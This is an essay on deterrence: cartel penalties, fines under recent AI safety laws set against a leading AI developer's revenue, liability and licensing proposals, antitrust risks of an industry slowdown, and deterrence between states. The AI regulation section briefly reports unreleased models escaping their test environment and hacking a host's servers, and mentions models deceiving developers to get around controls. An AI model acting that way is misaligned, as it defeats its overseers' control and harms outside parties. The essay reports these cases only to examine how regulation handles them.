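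Leniency programmes can also backfire because they reduce the fine for companies that confess. In some theoretical models, companies collude for as long as they can and then all rush to report when an investigation opens. If the first to report pays nothing, each member of a two-company cartel with an even chance of being first expects to pay half the fine. Leniency cases can also take up the competition authority's limited staff time. In Harrington and Chang's (2012) model, leniency always reduces the number of cartels if these cases take little work to prosecute, or if enforcement was very weak beforehand. If they take as much work as other cases and penalties are low, the programme draws staff away from finding unreported cartels, and the number of cartels rises.

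Connor and Lande would go further and pay individuals, and perhaps companies, about 10 per cent of the other members' fines for reporting a cartel. A reward would give even employees who face no fine a reason to confess.

### Fining the company or the manager

| Measure | What it changes in the condition |
|---|---|
| Fine on the company | Raises S for the company |
| Fine tied to turnover | Raises S in proportion to the company's size |
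| Personal fine or prison | Raises S for the person who decides |
| Loss of a licence | Raises S by the value of the business the company can no longer do |
| Leniency or a reward for informers | Raises p, but lowers S for whoever confesses |

A fine tied to turnover keeps its force as companies grow, but turnover is a poor measure of how much a company gained from the offence. The European Union caps a cartel fine at 10 per cent of the group's worldwide turnover in the previous year. A company with annual sales of €1 billion, all of one product, might gain €100 million a year from five years of price-fixing, or €500 million in total, but the EU could fine it at most €100 million. A conglomerate with sales of €20 billion that gained the same amount could face a fine of up to €2 billion. The cap therefore protects the specialised company more, even though that company may have depended more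 on the crime.

Personal penalties directly affect the manager's calculation. In the opening example, the manager stood to gain $1 million and expected to lose $500,000. If conviction also brought a year in prison, which Connor and Lande value at $6 million, the expected loss would rise to $2 million and the manager would hold back. The company's calculation would barely change. Connor and Lande add prison to a cartel's total penalties, where it is usually a small part (in 48 of the 75 cases nobody went to prison). That method probably understates how much prison can deter, because prison threatens the people who make the agreement.

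A company can offset a manager's punishment by paying the fine or providing a job after prison. Connor and Lande want prosecutors to forbid both as a condition of any plea bargain. The direct evidence that personal liability deters is also weaker than the theory suggests. For financial offences, Simpson and colleagues found that punishing companies was associated with less offending, while punishing individuals was associated with slightly more in one set of studies and made no significant difference in another.

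Losing a licence can be the largest penalty a company faces. A licence that brings in $50 million a year is worth about $500 million to a company that discounts the future at 10 per cent, and a regulator can take it away even if the company has no cash. But p may be low, because a regulator may hesitate to close a company that employs thousands of people or supplies something the public needs, and the company's managers know that. If a company needs the licence before it can do the dangerous thing, refusing the licence is denial, because it lowers q.

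### Calculation and habit

If companies only weighed costs, many American employers would have little reason to obey safety rules. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces in 2016. An employer with $40,000 worth of violations and an average chance of inspection could expect to pay about $375 a year, less than the cost of many repairs. Some employers evidently take that view. Johnson's figures imply that inspectors found a little over two violations at each workplace when there was no press release nearby. But there are hundreds of safety standards, and employers could as easily have broken two because they were confused as because they had weighed the costs.

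Paper mills have discharged, on average, about half the organic waste the law allowed. A company that weighs only costs might leave that margin in case of an accidental spill, especially if it expects to be fined for one, so the figure doesn't settle whether penalties explain the mills' behaviour. In *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, Alm and Shimshack draw on research into pollution, taxes and workplace safety to conclude that inspections and sanctions do deter, but that deterrence cannot fully explain how companies behave.

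Price-fixing gives some support to the habit view. If any company could gain 15 per cent of sales by joining a cartel, far more sales managers should be arranging one. Perhaps more managers are doing so than anyone knows, since most cartels stay hidden. Some markets also have too many competitors for an agreement to hold. Still, plenty of managers probably never consider price-fixing, because it is illegal and people they respect would be appalled.

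Companies that comply out of habit may still need to see others punished to keep complying. An honest paper mill pays for its filters, and a competitor that doesn't can undercut it. If the state never fines the competitor, the honest mill's managers either lose sales or start to feel foolish. So a fine can affect companies that had no plan to break the law, which may partly explain why the fines in Shimshack and Ward's study had a much larger effect than their size would suggest.

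## What does it cost an AI company to break the rules today?

Small fines were enough to cut pollution from American paper mills. The companies that build the most capable AI models have only recently come under comparable rules, through laws with penalties in three American states and the European Union. The American fines are so small relative to these companies' revenue that the state laws can deter only if being found out hurts a company much more than the fine does.

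### Four laws

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. According to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the rules cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year count as large. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, for each missing document, misleading statement, unreported incident or breach of its own framework.

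New York and Illinois have copied most of this. New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) sets the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, sets the same amounts and also requires a yearly outside audit from 2028.

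Under *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence. The same maximum applies if the provider refuses to hand over documents or give the Commission access to a model.

| Law | Largest fine | Who enforces it | How a breach could come to light |
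|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1m per violation | Attorney general | Company reports incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m | Attorney general | Company reports incidents within 72 hours; state oversight office |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1m, then $3m | Attorney general | Company reports incidents within 72 hours; whistleblowers; yearly audit from 2028 |
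| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15m | European Commission | Document requests; tests of the model; alerts from scientists |

New York's oversight office will sit in its Department of Financial Services. It will register developers, charge them fees and write further rules, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The scientists in the last row are an independent panel that can alert the EU's AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains.

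The three state laws reserve these fines for large developers. A laboratory with billions from investors but little revenue could train a model above the threshold, fail to report an incident and owe nothing. The EU's €15 million floor avoids that problem. None of the fines in the table applies to the executive who made the decision.

Legislators in California and New York had considered larger penalties. SB 53's maximum was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislature first passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, which a 2026 amendment reduced to the present figures (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A 2025 column in the New York Law Journal attributes New York's cut to pressure from the governor and calls the remaining stakes "modest".

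### Six and a half minutes of revenue

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, is the easiest leading developer to use as an example because it listed its shares in November 2026 and had to publish its finances. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives the company's annual revenue at its latest pace, which works out to about $222 million a day, or $154,000 a minute. Anthropic takes in enough to cover California's maximum fine in six and a half minutes, and the $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois in under twenty. New York's original $30 million fine would have taken a little over three hours, so the cut that the governor won made little difference to a company of this size.

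The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of the previous year's revenue, which equals eleven days of that year's revenue but less time at the current pace for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter commentary on the company's prospectus. A fine set in 2026 could therefore not exceed about $138 million, or 15 hours of revenue at the current pace. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the last quarter only matches October's pace, the maximum for a fine set in 2027 would rise to about $1.6 billion, or a week of revenue.

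The fine has to be compared with what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose Anthropic's framework requires another month of safety tests before it releases a new model. Its revenue is $6.75 billion a month, but waiting would cost much less than that, because customers would keep paying for the existing models. The loss would come from slower growth. Revenue in the third quarter was 47 per cent higher than in the second, or about 14 per cent a month. If the delay costs a month of growth at that rate, Anthropic loses roughly $900 million in that month, and more later if customers have moved to a competitor. It would save little on costs, because most of its contracts for computing power oblige it to pay whether or not it uses that power.

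The company warned in its filing that its growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). If growth fell to 3 per cent a month, the delay would cost about $200 million, which is still 200 times California's maximum penalty.

In the deterrence condition, skipping the tests brings in $900 million, and the California fine subtracts $1 million even if the company is certain to pay it. The attorney general would have to prove 900 separate violations to cancel the gain. It is unclear how courts will count violations, and a high count could make the law considerably stronger. The EU's 2026 maximum fine is also too small to cancel the gain, even if the company is certain to pay it. The likely 2027 maximum would be enough if the company put its chance of paying above 56 per cent.

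However, the company can release early without breaking the American rules. A large developer in California may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can drop the extra month of tests without a penalty. SB 53 makes it slightly costly to break a promise or hide an incident, but it has no penalty for releasing a dangerous model. The EU's Act goes further by requiring providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and a provider that ignores the request faces the 3 per cent fine.

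### Why a small fine might still matter

Supporters can reply that these laws were never meant to deter mainly through fines. The California legislature wrote that it wanted more transparency, and the evidence on burglars, taxpayers and paper mills suggests that the chance of being caught deters more than the size of the penalty. SB 53 adds several ways to detect problems. A developer has to report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The developer may not punish safety staff for reporting a danger or a violation. If such an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

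In Illinois, from 2028, an auditor with no financial interest in the developer will see its unredacted documents and judge whether it has complied. The developer will then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

Better detection raises the expected fine too little to matter. If an audit increases the chance of exposing a violation from 10 to 50 per cent, the expected cost of a $1 million fine goes from $100,000 to $500,000, which is about three minutes of revenue. Better detection therefore deters only if exposure leads to something worse than the fine. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) puts the company's value at around $2 trillion. If news of a violation cut that by 1 per cent, shareholders would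 lose $20 billion, and the same improvement in detection would raise their expected loss from $2 billion to $10 billion, far more than a month's delay would cost.

It is hard to know whether investors would react like that. Pollution has damaged companies' reputations much less than fraud has, and an AI disaster, like pollution, could mostly hurt people who are not customers. But a listed company that publishes a false statement about its safety work may also have deceived its shareholders, who can sue. Anthropic took on that risk when its shares began trading, and it may matter more to the company than all three state laws.

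Much of what the state learns will also stay private. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, the first due from 1 January 2027. Confidentiality makes honesty less risky for a company, which is a good reason for it, but a report that nobody outside the government reads cannot damage a reputation. Illinois's published audits are more likely to do so. But a company with something to hide could refuse to hire an auditor and pay $1 million the first year and up to $3 million a year afterwards. It might treat the fine as a business expense, though outsiders would notice the missing audit.

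The reporting rules also leave out many warning signs. Most of California's incident categories require a death, an injury or a disaster. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* mentions unreleased models that broke out of their test environment and hacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unless someone was hurt, a developer would have to report an event like that only if it involved this kind of deception. Legislators also dropped contractors from the whistleblower rules, which cover only employees whose work concerns serious incidents. No state pays whistleblowers a share of the fine.

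Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying it would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. According to the Daily Herald, both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois bill. This suggests that obeying these laws costs them little. The laws are still useful, since a company that already tests its models has reason to want its competitors held to the same standard, and it would now have to explain itself publicly before it stopped testing.

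Enforcement has had little time to begin. The New York and Illinois fines don't apply before 2027, so for now only the California and EU laws could lead to fines. Older and more general laws have cost AI companies much more. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover, and has received an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The settlement equals 1,500 maximum fines under SB 53 and about a third of the company's 2025 revenue.

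### Making disasters expensive

All of these fines are far smaller than the harm the laws are meant to prevent. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people harmed by its models could sue. Ordinary liability law already gives some of them that right, usually if they can prove that the company took too little care, which is difficult when experts disagree about how much care is enough.

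Strict liability would remove that obstacle, because a developer would be liable however careful it had been. This would work well for a cyberattack that does $5 billion of damage, because a leading developer could pay in full and would have reason to take even precautions that no court could check. For much larger harms the developer is judgment-proof, meaning that it could not pay the full damages. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 billion a year. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, and its shares would probably be worth little after such a disaster. A company in that position would expect to lose about $132 million a year, just over 1 per cent of the expected harm.

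Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a way round this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would combine strict liability with punitive damages for near-misses, incidents that did a modest amount of harm but could easily have gone much worse. The company would then pay for the risk of a disaster before one happened. If the model above also caused two near-misses a year, punitive damages of $5 billion for each would make the developer pay the full $10 billion a year on average. A company with revenue of $81 billion could afford that and would have a strong reason to make the model safer.

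The proposal works only if near-misses are frequent. If they happened only once in twenty years, each would have to cost the company $200 billion, which is again more than its cash. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred, and reasonable experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand. The US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be lawful, so a near-miss that did $1 million of damage might support an award of about $9 million. A legislature could perhaps set a statutory penalty instead.

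It would also need to raise the penalty for concealment. A developer that expected to pay $5 billion for an incident and $1 million for hiding it would have a strong incentive to hide it. Near-miss damages could therefore undo the benefits of incident reporting, unless hiding an incident cost more than admitting to it.

Compulsory insurance would turn a rare, enormous loss into a regular bill. If insurers could cover the whole $10 trillion, the fair premium would be $10 billion a year, and a developer that cut the risk to one in 10,000 would save $9 billion of it. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the entire insurance industry. If so, a law requiring full cover would amount to a ban. If the law required only $100 billion of cover, the fair premium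 would fall to $100 million and the developer would again pay for 1 per cent of the harm. The United States faced the same choice with nuclear power, and the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry limited insurance and capped their liability. Insurance might still help if insurers refused to cover developers that wouldn't let them inspect.

Licensing works by denial, so its effect does not depend on what the company owns. Each month without permission to train or release a model would cost a company like Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars. From 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers matters such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, which Anthropic earns in less than half a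 second.

For a harm that no company could pay for, licensing looks the strongest of these proposals, because it acts before the harm and doesn't depend on a run of warnings. But it is hard for the regulator, who has to recognise a dangerous model in advance and then withstand pressure from a company that loses money every day it waits. Wrongly granting a licence could allow the harm, and wrongly refusing one would delay whatever good the model would have done. Near-miss damages would be less demanding for officials and could work alongside a licence. The American state laws include neither.

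### When restraint carries a price too

A law that makes restraint more expensive weakens deterrence, just as a smaller fine does. Restraint is already expensive for a company that holds back alone. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that additional safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In thezvi's reading, the company will submit to outside evaluators but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

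AI companies may be breaking the law if they agree to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to pace its development of AI, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots had sued all four companies in a federal court in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that a subscription is worth less if rivals agree to progress more slowly, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

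According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs object only to a private agreement between companies to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or a government agency for regulation or an antitrust exemption. As further evidence of an agreement, they cite a July 2026 statement in which senior staff at several AI companies wrote that competitive pressure was too strong for any company to slow down alone.

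To win, the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement, which is harder than showing that their leaders liked the same essay. But even a modest chance of losing could matter, because American antitrust law allows private plaintiffs to recover three times their loss. If a court found that a slowdown had cost subscribers 5 per cent of the $20 billion they had paid, the damages would be $3 billion, and a 5 per cent chance of that has an expected cost of $150 million. On those figures, the expected cost of agreeing to slow down would be 150 times the maximum Californian fine for breaking a safety promise. Moran also mentions a suit that could push companies towards caution, in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

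Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that his company welcomed consistent federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Their disagreement matters much more if the companies want to agree on when to release models than if they only want to compare test results, which is unlikely to harm any customer. An agreement on release dates is the part of a slowdown that would change what each company gains by waiting, but a waiver for conversations might well not cover it.

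A good reason to keep any waiver narrow is that companies could profit from an agreement to hold back better products, as most of the cartels that courts have caught profited from price-fixing, while making it sound more respectable. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between powerful companies should not control AI safety, and he believes the technology could kill everyone if they do. His position still leaves room for government to impose a delay on every company at once. A binding rule would protect a cautious developer from losing customers to a careless one, without requiring any agreement between the companies.

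President Trump seems unlikely to support such a rule, since he has dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. An American rule also would not directly bind developers in China, so a company that feared Chinese competition could still expect to lose by waiting.

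## What makes a state believe that it will pay?

A court can force a company to pay a fine, but no court can do that to a powerful state. A government that threatens another has to carry out the threat itself, which usually hurts both. Sanctions make exporters lose customers, and wars kill soldiers on both sides. The target knows this, so p in the deterrence condition becomes largely its guess about whether the deterrer will choose to carry out the threat.

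In the running example, a sanction of 100 deters only if the actor thinks it is more than 50 per cent likely to be imposed. Suppose imposing it would cost the deterrer 60, and the actor sees a 30 per cent chance that the deterrer cares enough to bear that cost. The actor's expected cost is then 30, so it goes ahead. A larger threat may be even less effective. If a sanction of 200 would cost the deterrer 150, the actor might think it only 10 per cent likely, and the actor's expected cost would fall to 20.

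A state's threats are easiest to believe when it is defending its own territory. Mallory, in *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence*, calls this direct deterrence and contrasts it with extended deterrence, in which a state threatens to retaliate on behalf of an ally. A rival has more reason to doubt an extended threat, because the state making it would be risking its own people for an ally's interests.

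### Making a threat hard to take back

Schelling's solution was for the deterrer to give up some of its freedom to back down. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US Army by the research organisation RAND, lists ways of doing this, including treaties, public promises, military bases and troops in the path of an attack. Each means the deterrer would lose more by abandoning an ally. A deterrer that would lose 60 by imposing a sanction will impose it if it would lose 70 by backing down.

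In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between sinking costs, which means spending up front to show resolve, and tying hands, which means making it harder to back down later. Suppose a determined government values an ally's safety at 100 and a half-hearted one values it at 40, while defending the ally would cost either of them 60. Only the determined government would fight. If it spends 45 moving an army to the ally's border, a rival can tell that it is determined, because a half-hearted government wouldn't spend 45 to protect something it values at 40.

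A government ties its hands by making a promise that it would suffer for breaking. If the half-hearted government would lose 20 by fighting but 30 in votes and prestige by backing down, it fights. It loses nothing by making the promise if the rival holds back. Fearon concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg later examined a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that the fear of breaking a public promise had been crucial in any of them.

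Some threats are too terrible for a government to carry out deliberately. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war, and the deterrer wants to protect something worth 100. The rival won't believe that the deterrer would choose war. But the deterrer might send warships into disputed waters and accept a 6 per cent chance that somebody opens fire and starts one. Each side then has an expected loss of 60, which the deterrer can justify if the rival gives way, and which is enough to stop a rival that hoped to gain 50. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Frequent use is dangerous, because two governments that run a 6 per cent risk twelve times have a better than even chance of a war that neither wanted.

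Troops stationed on an ally's territory cost money, make it harder for their government to stay out of a war, and increase the chance that a small clash will escalate. Martini, Radin and colleagues (2023), in *Deterring Russia and Iran*, asked specialists which American military activities best signal commitment, and they ranked permanently stationed forces first. The researchers' statistical analysis found no significant deterrent effect from short naval visits and bomber flights, which may even have encouraged rivals to test American limits. That fits Fearon's argument, since a bomber that flies home the same week costs little and doesn't commit the government to anything.

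An alliance that votes on whether to retaliate must decide how many votes are enough. In the model in Aambø (2026), *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, an attacker expects to gain from attacking if the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C), where B is what the attacker gains if the allies don't retaliate and C is what it loses if they do. If B and C are equal, the chance of retaliation must be at least one half to deter an attack. Suppose each of four allies has an 80 per cent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 5 per cent chance after a false alarm.

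| Votes needed | Chance of retaliating after an attack | Chance of retaliating after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One of four | Over 99% | 19% |
| Three of four | 82% | 0.05% |
| All four | 41% | Almost zero |

Requiring unanimity fails to deter here, and letting any single ally decide is reckless. A majority rule also usually does best in Aambø's simulations. The figures assume that allies make their mistakes independently. Real allies share intelligence, so one false report could mislead all four.

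### Reputation and reassurance

Governments often fight, or say they are fighting, to protect their reputation for keeping promises. Mallory argues that a state which bluffs and then gives way leads rivals to expect more bluffs, and that this impression is hard to reverse. The usual example is President Obama's 2012 "red line", a warning to Syria's government against using chemical weapons. Syrian forces used them the next year, and instead of attacking, the United States accepted a deal under which Syria agreed to surrender its stockpile.

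The evidence on reputation is mixed. The political scientists Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press found that leaders judge a threat mainly by the deterrer's interests and power in the current dispute, not by how it behaved elsewhere. According to Mazarr and colleagues, later research suggests that leaders also consider the deterrer's recent dealings with them. On that view, the United States could have made its threats less believable to Syria by backing down there, without much changing how China judged them.

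A state also has to believe that it will be safe if it holds back. Promising safety can be harder than threatening punishment, because a state that gives up a weapon becomes easier to attack. Libya abandoned its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons.

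President Kennedy combined a threat with reassurance in Berlin in 1961. Large numbers of East Germans were leaving through the city, and the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, wanted Western forces out. Kennedy sent more troops and repeatedly said in public that an attack on West Berlin would mean general war. He also let the Berlin Wall stand, and the United States tacitly agreed to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Both sides kept what they cared about most, and Berlin was much quieter for the rest of the Cold War. Mazarr and colleagues cite similar results from the political scientist Paul Huth, who found that defenders who responded in kind to both firmness and concessions succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time.

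### Counting the wars that never happened

In 1984 Huth and Bruce Russett published the best-known attempt to measure deterrence between states. They collected 54 cases between 1900 and 1980 in which one state tried to deter an attack on another, and judged that deterrence succeeded in 31. Defenders succeeded more often when they had close economic ties to the state they were protecting, but having nuclear weapons made no clear difference.

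Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who prefer detailed case studies, went through the same list in 1990 and accepted only about ten of the 54 as real tests of deterrence. In many of the others, they saw no good evidence that the supposed attacker had meant to attack or that the supposed defender had tried to stop it.

A threat against a state that never meant to attack always appears to succeed. Suppose 100 states receive a threat, and 80 of them never meant to attack. If the threat stops half of the other 20, 90 states stay at peace. A researcher who counts all 90 as successes will report that threats work 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 50 per cent.

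Selection can also make deterrence look weaker than it is. Rivals rarely challenge a threat that everyone believes, so the most credible threats seldom lead to a crisis that researchers can count. The states that do start crises are unusually determined or badly informed.

Even in a well-documented war, it can be hard to tell whether deterrence worked. In August 2008 the Russian army defeated Georgia's and stopped before reaching the capital, Tbilisi, as the United States had urged. Mazarr and colleagues think Russia had little wish to take the city and probably did not find the American message threatening. American officials may have believed they were deterring an attack that Russia had little wish to make.

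Lebow's larger objection is that leaders who start crises are usually trying to escape a danger, such as losing power at home or falling behind a rival. Once they decide they must act, they persuade themselves that the other side won't respond, whatever the evidence. If so, a deterrer can do everything Schelling recommended and the actor's estimate of p will still be too low. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal rightly replied in 1989 that studying failures can't show how often deterrence fails. But Lebow's cases can still show *how* it fails, and they cast doubt on the assumption that governments read threats accurately.

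### How badly the aggressor wants it

Mazarr and colleagues tried to combine the two methods. They gathered 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to protect another country from attack. They counted 24 successes and 11 failures, and the other four cases were still going on. They rated each case on how motivated the aggressor was, how clear the United States was, how the local military forces compared, how much the United States had at stake, and whether the aggressor expected it to respond.

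The aggressor was highly motivated in nine of the 11 failures, and the researchers found no failure in which its motivation was low. They also found none in which the United States had been clear about both what it wanted to prevent and what it would do. Nor did they find any in which it had clear local military superiority, but deterrence often worked without that. In Berlin, for example, Soviet forces vastly outnumbered Western ones.

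Some of this evidence is weaker than it seems. The researchers knew how each case had ended, and someone who knows that Iraq invaded Kuwait will easily judge the American warnings vague. Governments also tend to make clear promises when they mean to keep them, so a clear promise may partly reflect a commitment that rivals could see anyway. And a low rating for motivation may mean only that the state was not going to attack.

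The study began with 16 factors from earlier research and kept 12. The four it dropped included the deterrer's reputation and how much the threatened response would hurt (S in the condition). Dropping S is only a weak parallel to the evidence that severity matters less than certainty in deterring crime, because the researchers did not rate reputation or severity across the 39 cases.

Their account of Iraq is more revealing than the totals. In July 1990 the American ambassador told Saddam Hussein that the United States had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait, and he invaded a week later. A blunt warning might have stopped him earlier in the year. By the summer, though, Iraq's economy was failing and he was convinced that the United States was plotting with Kuwait to overthrow him. His foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, recalled that Saddam believed Bush intended to destroy Iraq "with or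 without Kuwait". A punishment he expected either way gave him no reason to hold back, so a stronger threat might only have confirmed his fears. Yet in the war that followed, he did not use chemical weapons against American forces, because he and his advisers were sure that the United States would answer with nuclear weapons, and he believed he could avoid that by holding back.

Some aggressors can gain from a war without winning it. Egypt attacked Israel in 1973 without expecting a military victory, because fighting at all served its political aims. Israel's ability to defeat the attack therefore reduced the value of attacking much less than an outside observer would have calculated.

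### Misjudging the value of restraint

A deterrer can count an opponent's tanks, but it has to guess how much the opponent values holding back (r). Schaub argues that American analysts have usually made this guess with one of two models. In the Strategic Intent model, a government acts abroad to change what other states do. In the Internal Logic model, it acts abroad mainly to strengthen its position at home.

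During the Cold War, analysts applied both models to the Soviet government and reached opposite conclusions. The diplomat George Kennan supplied material for each. He wrote that Soviet leaders would expand wherever they could but were willing to retreat from superior force, which implies that firm threats would work. He also wrote that they needed a foreign menace to justify dictatorship at home. Later analysts who emphasised this need thought that neither threats nor goodwill would change Soviet behaviour, and favoured missile defences over arms control.

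A leader acting for a domestic audience may find a foreign threat useful for silencing critics, raising money and rallying supporters. In the running example, a 60 per cent chance of the 100 sanction cuts the value of acting from 70 to 10, below the 20 from restraint. But if defying a foreign threat is worth 30 to the leader at home, acting is worth 40 and the leader goes ahead. To deter the leader, the probability of the sanction must now be above 80 per cent.

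Schaub suggests a few ways round this. A state can protect likely targets quietly, which denies the leader both success and a visible enemy. It can threaten the leader's followers, who may care more about their homes than about the cause, or it can offer them something better. These are all hard for a government whose voters want to see it being tough. Outsiders also rarely know which model applies, since most leaders care about both audiences.

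### Sanctions on nuclear programmes

Efforts to stop nuclear weapons programmes are the closest precedent for penalising the development of a technology. For decades, governments have threatened states that tried to build the bomb, and have sometimes carried out the threats.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that sanctions work mainly by deterring states from starting nuclear weapons programs. Pakistan and North Korea both built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, but such cases leave out the states that never started. In the late 1970s, the US Congress made the threat more believable by passing laws that cut off aid to states seeking the means to make nuclear weapons. States that depended heavily on American trade or protection then had good reason not to start. Those that started anyway were mostly isolated states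 with little to lose, and sanctions could hardly stop them.

Suppose sanctions would cost one state 200 and another 10, and each expects an 80 per cent chance of facing them. The expected cost is 160 for the first state and 8 for the second. If both would gain 50 from a nuclear programme, only the second starts one. A study of only the states under sanctions would then show that sanctions failed every time, even though the threat of them stopped one of the two programmes.

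Miller's statistics covered countries from 1950 to 2000. He also studied South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on the United States for their defence and gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. His argument explains why sanctions seem to fail so often. It is harder to establish how many programmes sanctions prevented, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, spread during the same period, and American protection reduced some allies' need for a bomb.

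The threat also weakens when the deterrer needs the target's help. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, then resumed the aid in the early 1980s because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. A law can make sanctions automatic, but the legislature can also pass a waiver.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found that governments were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had recently fought the country, when it was highly autocratic, and when its foreign policy interests differed sharply from theirs. So the chance of an attack, p, depends heavily on which country is building the bomb.

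Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the usual example of a success, destroyed the reactor. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the Iraqi side, concluded that the raid led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme, using a slower and more difficult method. The attack lowered q and raised k, but it also made a weapon seem more necessary. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it. A single reactor that depends on foreign help is a much easier target than a programme with its own scientists and several sites.

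### Iran

Iran's programme has faced sabotage, sanctions, negotiation and war, and each affected its capability and its willingness to continue differently.

Around 2009, Stuxnet, a computer program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Stuxnet was a form of denial, but its makers kept it secret, so it gave Iran's leaders little reason to expect a further penalty if they carried on.

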